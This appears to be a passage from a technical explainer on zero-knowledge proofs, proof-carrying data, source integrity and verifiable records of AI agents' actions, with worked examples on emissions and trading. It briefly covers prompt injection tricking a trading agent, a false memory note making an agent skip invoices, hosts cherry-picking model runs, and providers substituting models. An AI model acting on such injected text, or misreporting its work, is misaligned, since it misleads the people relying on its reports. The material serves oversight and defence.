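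Agents in a chain also see each other's proofs, and one might be able to alter another's proof into a valid proof of a related statement, much as a bidder can turn an encrypted \$100 bid into an encrypted \$101 bid. Abdolmaleki, Campanelli and colleagues (2025) say in *On the Simulation-Extractability of Proof-Carrying Data* that this problem was completely unexplored for recursive proofs before their work.

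### False statements that pass the check

Most security proofs for Fiat-Shamir treat the hash function as a *random oracle*, a random function that parties can query but whose code nobody has. Real hash functions have public code, and an attacker can include that code in the computation it is proving.

Arnon and Yogev (2025) demonstrate the problem with a toy protocol in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*. The prover commits to a program and a private input, the verifier sends a random number $\rho$, and the prover reveals both the program and the input. The verifier accepts if the program returns either the claimed output or $\rho$. Because the prover fixes the program and input before $\rho$ is chosen, the program can return $\rho$ only by chance. But the Fiat-Shamir step replaces the random $\rho$ with a hash of the earlier messages. A cheating prover can then submit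 a program that computes the same hash and returns it, and the verifier accepts even if the program never returns the claimed output.

No sensible designer would include the second option, but in 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found an attack of this kind on a standard proof system based on the GKR protocol. The attack works whatever hash function the system uses. According to Arnon and Yogev, some systems of this type protect blockchain networks. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the setting "still highly contrived" and expected no practical breaks. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to variants of two other well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora, in cases where a program generates the statement to prove.

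The known attacks require the attacker to control the program. In the emissions chain, all the firms use one agreed rule and a cheat can choose only the data, so these attacks don't apply directly. They become relevant if the rule lets each firm bring its own program, which Chiesa and Tromer's framework allows. Recursion also makes it impractical to keep the hash function out of the computation, because each proof usually has to include the checking program, which calculates the hash.

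Fenzi provably prevents the attack on generated statements by calculating the first challenge from the statement itself rather than from the program that generates it. Arnon and Yogev give a more general defence, in which the prover must solve a puzzle before it can calculate the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes longer than running the program, so the program can't predict the challenge, while the verifier only has to check the solution. Arnon and Yogev proved this defence secure in an idealised model for protocols with three messages, but practical SNARKs often have many more.

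### Errors in the rule

An error in the rule or its translation into equations needs no clever mathematics to exploit. Suppose the buyer wants emissions per tonne, $q = T/t$, where $T$ is the total and $t$ the weight. Proof systems handle multiplication more easily than division, so a programmer writes

$$q \cdot t = T.$$

If the supplier enters 0 for both the total and the weight $t$, any $q$ satisfies the equation, so the supplier can prove 300 kg per tonne, or 3. The proof is sound and the statement is true, but it isn't the statement the buyer had in mind. The programmer has to add a condition that $t$ is not zero. Tests with honest data would probably never reveal the omission, since an honest firm doesn't ship zero tonnes.

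Numbers that wrap around cause similar errors. Modulo a prime, $-100$ is equivalent to a positive number, so a rule that only adds figures would let a firm subtract emissions. A *range proof*, which shows that a hidden number lies between two limits, prevents this. In their 2012 article, Chiesa and Tromer call finding useful rules "a problem in its own right", and better proof systems don't make it easier. The agents should agree on both the equations and the rule in words, and have someone other than the prover check that the two match.

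### Folding

Checking a SNARK inside another SNARK takes a lot of computation, because every operation of the checking program becomes one or more equations. *Proof-Carrying Data without Succinct Arguments* (Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues, 2020) showed that agents can avoid much of this work by postponing the slow checks and combining them. *Nova* (Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, 2022) went further with *folding*, which merges two unchecked sets of equations into one. If the merged set has a solution, both originals almost certainly had one.

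Take the equation $x^2 = y$ and two solutions, $(3, 9)$ and $(5, 25)$. The verifier picks a random $r$, say 2, and the prover adds the first solution to $r$ times the second, which gives $x = 3 + 2 \cdot 5 = 13$ and $y = 9 + 2 \cdot 25 = 59$. But $13^2 = 169$, not 59, because squares don't add up this way. Nova therefore uses a relaxed equation,

$$x^2 = u y + E,$$

in which an ordinary solution has $u = 1$ and $E = 0$. Before it learns $r$, the prover commits to a correction for the mixed terms, $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 5 - 9 - 25 = -4$. The merged solution then has $u = 1 + 2 = 3$ and $E = 2 \cdot (-4) = -8$, and indeed $169 = 3 \cdot 59 - 8$.

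If the second solution had been false, say $(5, 26)$, the merged equation would hold for at most two values of $r$, and the prover would have to commit to its correction before knowing $r$. The verifier holds Pedersen commitments to the solutions and never sees the solutions themselves. It can combine the commitments in the same way by multiplication.

At each step, the prover folds the previous step into a running total and proves only that it folded correctly. This proof takes about 20,000 equations per step, less than a tenth of what recursion with earlier SNARKs required. At the end, the prover makes one ordinary SNARK for the merged equations. On a 16-core server, Kothapalli and colleagues measured about one microsecond per equation for each step and 24 microseconds per equation for the final proof. With a million equations per step, each step therefore takes about one second and the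 final proof about 25 seconds. The final proof is 8 to 9 KB.

Nova folds a sequence of steps by one prover. A product's history may instead form a graph, with several suppliers feeding into one product. *HyperNova*, a successor to Nova, makes such graphs easier to handle because it can fold several sets of equations at once. In *NeutronNova* (2026), most of the work of folding is committing to the data.

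Folding between firms creates a privacy problem that a single prover doesn't have. To continue the chain, the next firm needs the merged solution, not just a commitment to it. If the parts maker receives 13 and 59 and already knows one of the two original solutions, it can subtract that one and recover the other. *HyperNova* addresses this by folding in a random solution first, which masks the real ones. The firms could also make a full zero-knowledge proof at every handover, which would take 25 seconds each time in the example above. In *LatticeBlindFold*, Dall'Ava (2026) warns that in nearly all folding schemes after Nova, the messages exchanged during folding also leak information about the hidden data, and offers a first lattice-based scheme designed to prevent this.

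Nova's commitments rely on elliptic curves, which have been in doubt since the warnings of December 2026. *Neo and SuperNeo* (Nguyen and Setty, 2026) presents folding schemes that should withstand quantum computers. Jolt, a16z crypto's proof system, doesn't use folding but has also moved from elliptic curves to lattices. It uses module lattices, the type that Anthropic's new quantum algorithm targets, although no practical attack on them is known. A later break would let people forge new proofs but wouldn't invalidate a check the buyer had already made.

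Jolt proves the execution of ordinary programs, so programmers don't have to write equations by hand. By its developers' measurements, the lattice version proves over 2 million processor cycles per second on a laptop, or over 10 million with the laptop's graphics chip, and its proofs are smaller than 100 KB. At those speeds, proving one second of computation on a 3-gigahertz processor would take about 25 minutes, or 5 minutes with the graphics chip. a16z crypto puts the overhead at roughly 10,000 times the original computation, down from millions of times four years earlier. The released version does not yet include zero knowledge, which the developers plan to add, so the supplier could use it to prove a calculation quickly but not to keep its figures secret.

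## Checking that the data behind a proof is real

In the three-firm emissions chain, the agreed rule required an approved meter company to sign each firm's reading. Without that requirement, any firm could have made a valid proof about an invented figure. Beyond validity, a proof needs *source integrity*, which means that its number is the one held by the real source, such as a meter, a bank or an order book.

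### A hidden order and a public limit

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a gateway that lets one agent prove a fact about a private number to another. In the main example, a trading agent wants to place a \$7.35 million order for a client, and a risk agent has to confirm that the order is within the client's \$10 million limit but doesn't need the exact amount.

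The trading agent commits to the amount in cents, $v = 735{,}000{,}000$:

$$C = vG + rH.$$

This is the Pedersen commitment in the additive notation of elliptic curves, where $G$ and $H$ are public points and $r$ is a random number. From $C$, anyone can calculate a commitment to the unused part of the limit, $d = \text{cap} - v$, without knowing $v$:

$$C_d = \text{cap} \cdot G - C = (\text{cap} - v)G - rH.$$

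The agent then proves that both $v$ and $d$ lie between 0 and $2^{32} - 1$. Here $d$ is 265,000,000, so both statements are true. For an order of \$12.5 million, $d$ would be $-250{,}000{,}000$, which wraps around to a very large number outside the range. Without the proof about $v$, an agent could commit to a negative amount and $d$ would still be in range.

The simplest range proof works bit by bit. To show that a hidden number is between 0 and 7, the prover commits separately to its three binary digits, and the verifier checks that $C = C_0 + 2C_1 + 4C_2$. The prover also has to show that each digit is 0 or 1. If a digit is 0, $C_i$ is a multiple of $H$, and if it is 1, $C_i - G$ is a multiple of $H$. The prover gives a genuine Schnorr proof of the true statement and simulates a proof of the other, and the verifier can't tell which proof is simulated. A simulation requires choosing the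 challenge in advance, but the two challenges must add up to a hash of the conversation, so the prover can simulate only one of the proofs.

For a 32-bit number, this method took 749 milliseconds and produced 28.3 KB. Bulletproofs, a 2018 method whose proofs grow only with the logarithm of the number of bits, took 6.2 milliseconds to make a 608-byte proof and 1.0 millisecond to check it. Those figures are for one range statement on one virtual processor core. The limit needs two range statements, so separate proofs would total 1,216 bytes and take about 12 milliseconds to make and 2 to check. Combining them would reduce the size to 672 bytes, according to the formula for Bulletproofs. Either way, the proof is fast enough for most exchanges between agents.

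The Fiat-Shamir hash covers a fresh nonce from the gateway, the order's reference number, both agents' identities and the version of the rule, so that an agent can't reuse a proof. A governance team signs each rule, so a compromised agent can't register a looser limit for itself. The gateway contains no language model. Malicious text could trick the trading agent into writing that an order complies, but it couldn't make a false range statement pass the check.

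Gopalakrishna found that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which carries messages between agents, can identify who is calling but have no field for a proof about data. The gateway adds an optional attachment for this proof to both protocols and blocks any governed action that arrives without it. The block works only if the agent has no other route to the trading venue.

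In eleven adversarial experiments, the system rejected altered proofs, proofs replayed for a different request or rule version, and rules without a valid governance signature. It also detected an edited log entry. None of 2,000 random forgeries succeeded, though Gopalakrishna calls this a sanity check, since random attempts would almost never succeed even against a flawed scheme. Nineteen further checks, run over MCP and A2A, also passed. The experiments don't cover an agent that commits to \$7.35 million for an order worth \$12.5 million. A range proof couldn't detect this, because the committed number obeys the rule.

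The proofs also don't stop the gateway or anyone watching the network from seeing which rule an agent invoked, for whom and when. A burst of checks against a trading limit, for example, suggests that a client is trading heavily. Gopalakrishna mentions padding and batching as possible remedies but didn't test them.

### Tying the proof to the program that read the data

Gopalakrishna suggests placing the proving program next to the order database and having the database sign the commitment, so that the trading agent never handles the amount. Alternatively, the database could sign the amount and give it to the agent, which would then know it but couldn't change it.

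A third design runs the proving program in a TEE and uses remote attestation to show which program made the commitment. Simply sending the attestation along with the proof isn't enough. A dishonest agent could run the approved program on the real order, keep the attestation, and attach it to a proof about a number of its own. Gopalakrishna therefore binds the two in both directions:

- The attestation contains a hash of the commitment, the rule and its version, the nonce and the order reference, so it is valid only for that commitment and request.
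- The proof's Fiat-Shamir challenge depends on a hash of the attestation, so nobody can later present the proof with a different attestation.

The governance team also signs the measurement of the approved program. Rebuilding the program changes its measurement, so the team has to sign again after every update.

So far, Gopalakrishna has tested this design only with a mock attestation authority whose secret key anyone can derive. The tests show that the software accepts matching documents and rejects mismatched ones, but not that it is secure against a dishonest host. On real hardware, the attestation would add several kilobytes to the message, and it is unknown how long checking it would take. The published attacks that forge attestations would also defeat this binding.

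The attestation doesn't show what data the program received, either. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have no network connection of their own, so everything passes through a host that may be hostile. The program would have to open an encrypted connection to the order database from inside the enclave and include the database's expected identity in the code that the attestation covers. The host could then delay the data but not change it. Gopalakrishna specifies this connection but hasn't built it.

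### Sources that can vouch for a number

If the number comes from another organisation, the agent can use evidence from that organisation instead. Kleppmann lists several kinds of evidence that can serve as inputs to a zero-knowledge proof.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Record signed by its source | The source issued exactly this record | The record may be false or out of date |
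| Reading from a signing sensor | A device with an approved key produced the reading | Somebody may have bypassed the device or stolen its key |
| Digital certificate | A certification body reached this verdict | The inspection may have missed something, or conditions may have changed |
| Email with a DKIM signature | The sender's mail system sent this text | The sender may have lied |
| Notarised web session | A website delivered this data | The website's data may be false, or the notary may have colluded |

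Mail systems already use the DKIM standard to detect forged senders. The sending domain's server signs each message, so a supplier could prove that a customer confirmed a delivery without revealing the rest of the email.

A signature can be trusted only as far as its key can be linked to a real organisation or device. *Energy Attestation Tokens* (2026), an internet draft on signed energy readings, allows a meter's manufacturer, a certification authority or the meter's operator to vouch for its key. If a supplier vouches for its own meter's key, the buyer is relying on little more than the supplier's word.

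### Notarising a web session

Most websites protect connections with TLS, the encryption behind "https", but don't sign their pages. In TLS, the browser and the server share secret keys and use them to attach a tag to each message. The browser can use the tag to check that a message came from the server, but the tag doesn't prove this to anyone else, because the person using the browser has access to the same keys and could forge a bank statement with a valid tag.

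TLSNotary, a protocol from a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation, solves this by splitting the browser's role between two parties. According to TLSNotary's *Introduction*, the website needs no changes, and the connection looks ordinary to it. For example, the supplier could use TLSNotary to show the buyer one line of its bank statement.

1. The supplier connects to the bank, and the two agents jointly act as one client. According to TLSNotary's *Key Exchange*, the bank gets the session secret as usual, while each agent gets only a share.
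2. Using secure multi-party computation, the agents encrypt the supplier's request and process the bank's reply. The buyer sees neither the password nor the statement. The supplier can't forge a reply, because it doesn't have the full key.
3. The supplier commits to the contents of the session.
4. It reveals the chosen line and hides the rest, or gives a zero-knowledge proof of a fact such as "the balance is above \$100,000".
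5. The buyer checks this against the commitment and confirms from the bank's certificate that it was the bank's server that took part.

If the buyer takes part in the supplier's session with the bank, it has to trust only the bank and the authority that certified the bank's website, not the supplier or any intermediary. A buyer that can't be online can rely on a notary, which takes the buyer's place in the session and signs the result. The supplier can then show the same signed session to many buyers, but the supplier and the notary can forge a session if they collude. A buyer can guard against this by requiring signatures from several notaries, since all of them would have to collude.

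IPTF, an Ethereum group that advises institutions on privacy, warns that a notarised session can be technically valid even if the website supplied false data. The notary can also tell that a session took place and may see details of the connection. IPTF recommends against notarised sessions where the source already issues signed records, because notarising then adds complexity for no benefit. If banks signed their statements, the supplier wouldn't need TLSNotary for this purpose.

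Joint computation makes the session slower. In tests published in January, TLSNotary (2026) took about 5 seconds to process a 10 KB reply, or 10 seconds in a browser. In April, TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) announced a newer option that is about ten times faster on real connections. The verifier sits between the supplier and the bank and records the encrypted traffic, and the supplier later proves in zero knowledge what the traffic contained. But the supplier holds the full key in this mode, so it can pass off false data if it can redirect the verifier's connection to a server that impersonates the bank. TLSNotary recommends the slower mode for adversarial provers and high-stakes claims, which covers most dealings between firms that don't know each other.

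TLSNotary works with TLS 1.2 but not the newer TLS 1.3, and PSE, the lab that develops it, lists work on 1.3 as paused on its roadmap. TLSNotary and Bulletproofs both depend on elliptic curves, so the December 2026 warnings may apply to both. IPTF describes post-quantum key exchange inside such a joint computation as an unsolved problem.

### From bank payments to green steel

Kleppmann's example of how to combine such evidence is a steel company that claims to use a low-carbon process. It makes iron with hydrogen from renewable power and melts it in an electric furnace, while a conventional blast furnace burns coke, a fuel made from coal. A sample of the steel may reveal the process, but not how much carbon went into producing the hydrogen and electricity. The company could support its claim in these steps:

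1. It uses TLSNotary to prove that a list of payments came from its bank.
2. It links each payment to a digital invoice with product and emissions data.
3. It proves that the invoices include large purchases of renewable electricity and green hydrogen, and none of coke. The sellers of the electricity and hydrogen supply proofs of their own, which the company's proof checks recursively.
4. It proves that it isn't reselling another producer's high-emission steel.

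A single zero-knowledge proof would cover all of this, so the buyer wouldn't see any payments or suppliers' names.

Chemistry can help with the last step. Turning iron oxide into a tonne of iron takes at least 54 kg of hydrogen if nothing else is used to remove the oxygen. If the company bought 54 tonnes of hydrogen and sold 2,000 tonnes of new iron, at least half of that iron must have come from somewhere else. A rule that compares purchases with sales would expose this even if every document were genuine.

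Kleppmann's research centre, CCTI, aims to apply this method to many industries. Cambridge runs the centre with the SINE Foundation, the research lab Ink & Switch and the startup Light Squares. CCTI describes the method as a combination of mechanisms that tie data to its sources and private proofs that combine the resulting evidence. Kleppmann announced the centre in October 2026, and the steel example is still a plan. His group's work on data centres is the closest thing to a working test.

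### Emissions from a data centre

Man, Jaffer and colleagues (2025), in *Emission Impossible*, designed a way for a data centre to report each customer's emissions without revealing its business. A customer's emissions are

$$CE = I \cdot X \cdot C,$$

where $I$ is the carbon intensity of the electricity, $X$ the data centre's total consumption and $C$ the customer's share. With 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, 5 million kilowatt-hours and a share of 0.01%, the customer is responsible for 100 kg. The total and the share are trade secrets, because they show how much business the data centre does.

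A smart meter signs the consumption reading, the manufacturer signs the meter's key, and a certificate authority signs the manufacturer's key. The electricity supplier signs the carbon intensity, and its key has a similar certificate. The data centre then proves that all the signatures are valid and that it multiplied the two figures correctly. In the simplified example, the customer sees only the 100 kg and the authority's public key.

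This first design did not check each customer's share, so the operator could have told every customer that its share was small. A poster by Man presents a later version with separate proofs for the total emissions, the shares and each customer's result. The proofs show that the shares add up to 100% and that each is roughly proportional to the customer's bill.

Suppose customers A, B and C pay \$50,000, \$30,000 and \$20,000, and only A and B care about emissions. The operator could assign them 40%, 24% and 36% of its emissions, which adds up to 100%. But C would then have 1.8 percentage points per \$1,000, compared with 0.8 for A and B, so a rule that allowed only 0.9 to 1.1 would reject the report. The rule would also reject an invented customer with a large share and no bill. But large discounts would require wider limits, which would give the operator more room to cheat.

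The customer records form a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. For a million customers, about 20 hashes are enough to connect one record to the root. Customers also need to know that they all have the same root. Otherwise, an operator could prepare a separate tree for each customer and assign most of the emissions to invented customers. Man and colleagues suggest a public log in which customers can look up their encrypted entries.

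In a later paper with the same main title, *Emission Impossible*, Man and Kleppmann (2026) estimate that the system would cost an operator with a million customers \$150 a month, plus one cent for each report requested. If every customer requested one report a month, the monthly total would be \$10,150. A proof is 37 KiB, and a customer can check it in under a second.

This overhead is low enough for routine use, but it covers only the proofs. The prototype, published as *Software/code supporting "Emission Impossible"*, comes with a generator for sample data, and the results don't show how reliable signed meters would be in a working data centre. The model also includes only emissions from electricity, not those from making the computers.

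### Proving that something did not happen

Showing that the steel company bought no coke is harder than showing that it bought hydrogen. One genuine invoice can support the hydrogen claim, but ruling out a coke purchase requires a complete list of the company's purchases.

If a list is complete, proving that something is absent from it is straightforward. Suppose the company commits to an alphabetical list of everything it bought. If "cement" and "copper" are next to each other, "coke" can't be on the list, because it would come between them. A zero-knowledge proof can establish this without revealing the two neighbours. *zkSBOM* (2026) uses a related tool, *zero-knowledge sets*, for the list of components in a software product. The publisher commits to the list, then answers whether a given component is on it without revealing the others.

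*zkSBOM* is the first to analyse how public knowledge can weaken this protection for such lists. If a proof shows that a product contains library A, and A is publicly known to require library B, the reader learns that the product contains B too.

The proof covers only the committed list, and the prover may have left something out of it. *VeriSBOM* (2026) points out that a publisher who discloses only part of a component list could omit a vulnerable component without the recipient noticing. The steel company could similarly pay for coke from a second bank account, use a stockpile bought in an earlier year, or buy through a sister company. An operator with several data centres could leave out a meter.

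Man and colleagues propose linking emissions records to financial ones. The steel company could prove that the payments in its emissions claim add up to the total paid to suppliers in its audited accounts. If it hid a payment, the totals would not match, provided the accounts cover the second bank account. The check would still not cover a sister company with separate accounts. The buyer would need a rule that covers the whole corporate group and the opening and closing stocks of coke.

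Sometimes part of the history is unknown. *OreProof* (Hrabar, Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues, 2026), a prototype for tracing gold, certifies only the origin it can verify and flags unknown inputs in blended metal. If a refiner melts 70 kg of gold from documented mines with 30 kg of undocumented scrap, the record should show 30% as unknown. This is more accurate than a yes-or-no label, and it stops a refiner from improving its record by discarding paperwork.

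### Colluding suppliers and compromised meters

Suppose the steel company asks a friendly firm to invoice it for hydrogen the firm never delivers. The company pays the invoice, and the firm returns the money through a third business. The bank's data and the invoice's signature are genuine, so the proof passes.

The buyer can make this fraud harder by requiring the hydrogen seller to prove that it bought enough electricity to make the gas. The two firms would then need to involve an electricity supplier or fake a meter reading. Each further requirement adds another party that has to lie, but the proofs add little if one owner controls the whole chain. Evidence from a party that would lose money by lying is more useful. An electricity company, for example, has a reason to check the meters it uses for billing.

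That incentive covers only electricity that the company sells. If a data centre bypasses the meter, the electricity company loses revenue and may investigate. But if the data centre runs its own diesel generator, the meter correctly records less electricity from the grid, and the emissions claim leaves out the diesel. Someone with access to a meter's secret key could sign any reading. A technician could also connect the meter to the wrong circuit by mistake, or the operator could apply a carbon intensity from another region.

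Comparing a building's main meter with the meters inside it can reveal some of these problems, and fuel purchases may expose the generator. Man and colleagues also suggest random inspections. They expect proofs to allow frequent automatic checks between manual audits, which companies would still need.

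## Records and proofs of what an AI agent did

Signed meter readings and notarised bank sessions show where a figure came from, but not what an agent did with it. Suppose the steel company's agent, which contains a language model, is given 40 invoices and reports that none is for coke. Before relying on this report, the buyer may want to know which model read the invoices, what instructions it had and whether it opened all 40.

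### What a complete record would hold

| Part of the run | What to record | What the buyer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact weights, number format and settings | The company used the model it named |
| Instructions | Standing instructions and the request itself | Nobody told the agent to ignore fuel purchases |
| Retrieved evidence | Each document the agent opened, with its version | The agent opened all 40 invoices |
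| Tool calls | Inputs, results and error messages | A search covered the right year |
| Memory | What the agent stored and read, and when | An old note saying "no coke" didn't replace the check |
| Messages to other agents | Text, sender, recipient and order | A helper agent didn't skip half the invoices |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) surveys 71 works on records of what AI agents did. It separates artifacts, such as an invoice, from events, such as opening the invoice, much as the PROV standard separates entities from activities. It sorts the links between artifacts and events into four groups, each of which needs different evidence.

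| Kind of link | Example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | The agent opened invoice 17 | Read the log |
| Derivation | Its summary restates invoice 17 | Compare the two texts |
| Causal | Without invoice 17, its answer would have been different | Usually, run the agent again without the invoice |
| Support | Invoice 17 justifies the answer | Judge the contents |

Information can cause an agent's decision without justifying it. For example, a false note in the agent's memory can cause it to skip an invoice.

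The software that runs the agent may log a link, somebody may infer it afterwards, or the agent may declare it, for example by citing a source. Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest, because a model can cite a passage that doesn't support its claim.

One comparison of monitoring and provenance systems distinguishes three levels of protection against later changes: a plain log, a tamper-evident record and an attested one. None of the systems compared is reported to produce signed, tamper-evident or attested records, so an outsider has to trust whoever holds the log. None of the 25 benchmarks it catalogues evaluates the whole chain, from evidence, tools and memory to safety and recovery.

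Wang and colleagues started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, so they may have missed some systems. The IETF drafts on signed receipts for agents' actions, for example, propose tamper-evident records. But a signed log can still be incomplete, and nobody can measure what is missing by looking only at the log. Wang and colleagues suggest testing a logging system in an environment that records everything and comparing the two records.

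### Proofs, sealed hardware and repeated runs

An outsider who doesn't trust the log can ask for evidence about the model's computation. The provider can supply a succinct proof, run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that attests to the program, or let other parties repeat the run.

Two machines can both run a model correctly and still get different answers, which complicates what seems the simplest check, repeating the run. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, $(1000 + 4) + 4$ gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down each time, while $1000 + (4 + 4)$ gives 1010. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that a model's results change with the GPU software, the number of requests processed together and the order of the sums. If such a difference changes one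 word of the answer, every later word may change too.

Checkers can allow for small differences, as TOPLOC does when it compares features of the model's internal values, but some cheating may then fall within the allowed difference. Alternatively, everyone can use a version of the model with exact integer arithmetic. If two servers disagree, they can then find the first step at which their results differ by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps. A referee recomputes only that step. This works if at least one of the servers is honest, but both need the model's weights.

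| | Succinct proof | Attested hardware | Repeated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Roughly 40 to 95 times the original in late 2026 | Often below 7% | A full run for each checker |
| What the outsider trusts | Cryptographic assumptions | The chip maker, the program and the machine's physical security | At least one honest checker, or a majority |
| Who can see the weights and prompts | Only the provider, if the proof is zero-knowledge | The program inside the TEE | Every checker |

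### The cost of proving a model's answer

The 15-minute proving time that people still cite for a model with 13 billion parameters comes from zkLLM, a system published in 2024, and is now out of date.

| System | Date | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
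| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

FlashProve and Sable each used a single GPU. Both rely on hash functions instead of elliptic curves, so the December 2026 warnings about elliptic curves don't affect them directly.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve on 2 November. Its authors include Alessandro Chiesa, who co-invented proof-carrying data. One reason they give for the work is that a service routing requests between models could secretly substitute a cheaper one. Llama 4 Maverick uses only 16.15 billion of its parameters for each token, so proving its inference takes much less computation than its total size suggests. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts the proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-GPU server needs to read the same text. Pogorelec (2026), in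 *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 70 to 95.

FlashProve hides the model's weights, and its proofs are about 18.8 MB. By default, a proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. According to Solberg, if someone cuts a reply short, it still passes as a shorter reply.

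Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choices between possible words and the decision to stop. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, so proving 100 calls of that length would cost an agent \$6.40 and take about two and a half hours on one GPU. Each of these proofs is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

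Both systems prove the computation of an integer version of the model, so the proof applies only if the provider serves that version. In Solberg's tests of Qwen2.5, the most likely next token differed between the integer version and the ordinary model at 13.7% of positions. The effect on complete tasks was smaller. The integer version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 83.2% for the ordinary model, and scored 0.6 percentage points lower on school mathematics problems.

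Song objects that commercial providers won't replace the version they serve, and proposes checking random samples of the ordinary floating-point computation within a tolerance. If half of the computation is wrong, 105 random samples all miss the errors with probability $2^{-105}$. A provider that tried $2^{64}$ times would succeed with a probability of about $2^{-41}$. But with the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. The prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time to make a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so the method hasn't yet been shown to be fast enough for large models.

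*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that also checks only part of the computation. The provider commits to all the model's internal values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals those along one path through the network. In the same tests, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an inference by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The lighter method reveals the weights along the path and gives much weaker evidence about the rest of the computation.

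### Agents that call a model through a provider

Many agents are small programs that run on one company's server and send prompts to another company's model. The *host*, which runs the program, can change the prompt, edit the model's reply or make one up. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues report in *VET Your Agent* (2025) that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

They find that none of the three methods suits such agents:

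- A succinct proof has to come from the model's provider, which would have to change its service. They also considered proofs impractical for models much larger than GPT-2. The November 2026 systems have overtaken that estimate, but a host still can't make a proof without the provider's help.
- A provider would likewise have to move its model into TEEs and pass the attestations on to customers.
- Outsiders can't repeat a run without the weights, and the prices or web pages that the agent read may have changed since.

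Their framework, VET, gives each agent an *Agent Identity Document* that names its model and tools and specifies how to check the output of each, for example with a particular notary's public key. The document's hash is the agent's identity, so a host can't replace the declared model and keep the same identity. A verifier checks the evidence for each call and confirms that the calls fit together, with each tool's result appearing unchanged in the next prompt. Grigor and colleagues prove that the whole record is sound if the evidence for every component is sound, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can defeat any one of the component checks.

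For calls to the model, they use notarised web sessions, which require no changes by the provider and hide the prompt from the notary. For public data such as market prices, they use a proxy in a TEE, which is faster but handles the text unencrypted. They measured the time per message with a 500-byte request and a 1 KB reply.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Notarised, first message | Notarised, 32nd message |
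|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

Notarising takes longer as a conversation grows, because each request includes the whole conversation so far and there is more text to notarise. For the first message, the total time is less than three times that of a direct call, which Grigor and colleagues describe as typical. By the 32nd message, four of the five models take more than three times as long as a direct call, and Ministral 3B takes almost eight times as long. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older messages to keep the conversation short.

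VeriTrade is a trading agent that reads cryptocurrency prices and betting odds through the TEE proxy, then asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for a decision in a notarised session. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model call also went through the proxy. That is fast enough for an agent that trades every hour but too slow for one that competes on speed.

The notarised session shows that the reply came from the provider's server, but not which weights produced it. VET assumes the provider is honest. In the GPT-4o test, the calls went to RedPill, another company that offers the model, so the session would identify RedPill's server, not OpenAI's.

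The host can also choose which runs to show. If it asks the model ten times whether to buy and gets nine refusals, it can present the one approval with genuine evidence. The prototype doesn't prevent the host from reusing old evidence either. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or public random numbers, which would expose old evidence but wouldn't reveal whether the host had picked among fresh runs. To prevent such picking, the agents would need a rule that fixes the number of attempts and a way to detect undisclosed ones.

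### A proof for every turn

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses recursive proofs to connect the steps of an agent's run. The agent runs in a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, which executes an ordinary program and produces a proof that the program ran correctly. The agent's identity includes a commitment to its program, so a thief who steals the agent's signing key still can't make a valid proof for different code.

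Before the first turn, the system proves that the owner's face matches a stored template and that the agent's settings match a version registered on a blockchain. Turn $t$ then works like this:

1. The agent starts from its previous state, $S_{t-1}$, and receives a request, $q_t$.
2. It sends a prompt to a remote model and gets the reply $a_t$.
3. It carries out the tool call in that reply and gets the result $o_t$.
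4. It records the new state, $S_t = (S_{t-1}, q_t, a_t, o_t)$, and publishes the hash $H(S_t)$.
5. It makes a proof $\pi_t$ that the previous proof was valid and led to $S_{t-1}$, that $a_t$ came from the named server, and that the committed program processed it correctly.

A buyer needs to check only the last proof. Without the links between turns, a dishonest agent could omit a payment authorisation or present the same turn twice, even if each proof was valid on its own.

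Lin and colleagues tested the system on a computer with an Apple M1 chip.

| Step | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's face | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Settings | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| Turn 1 | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Turn 2 | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
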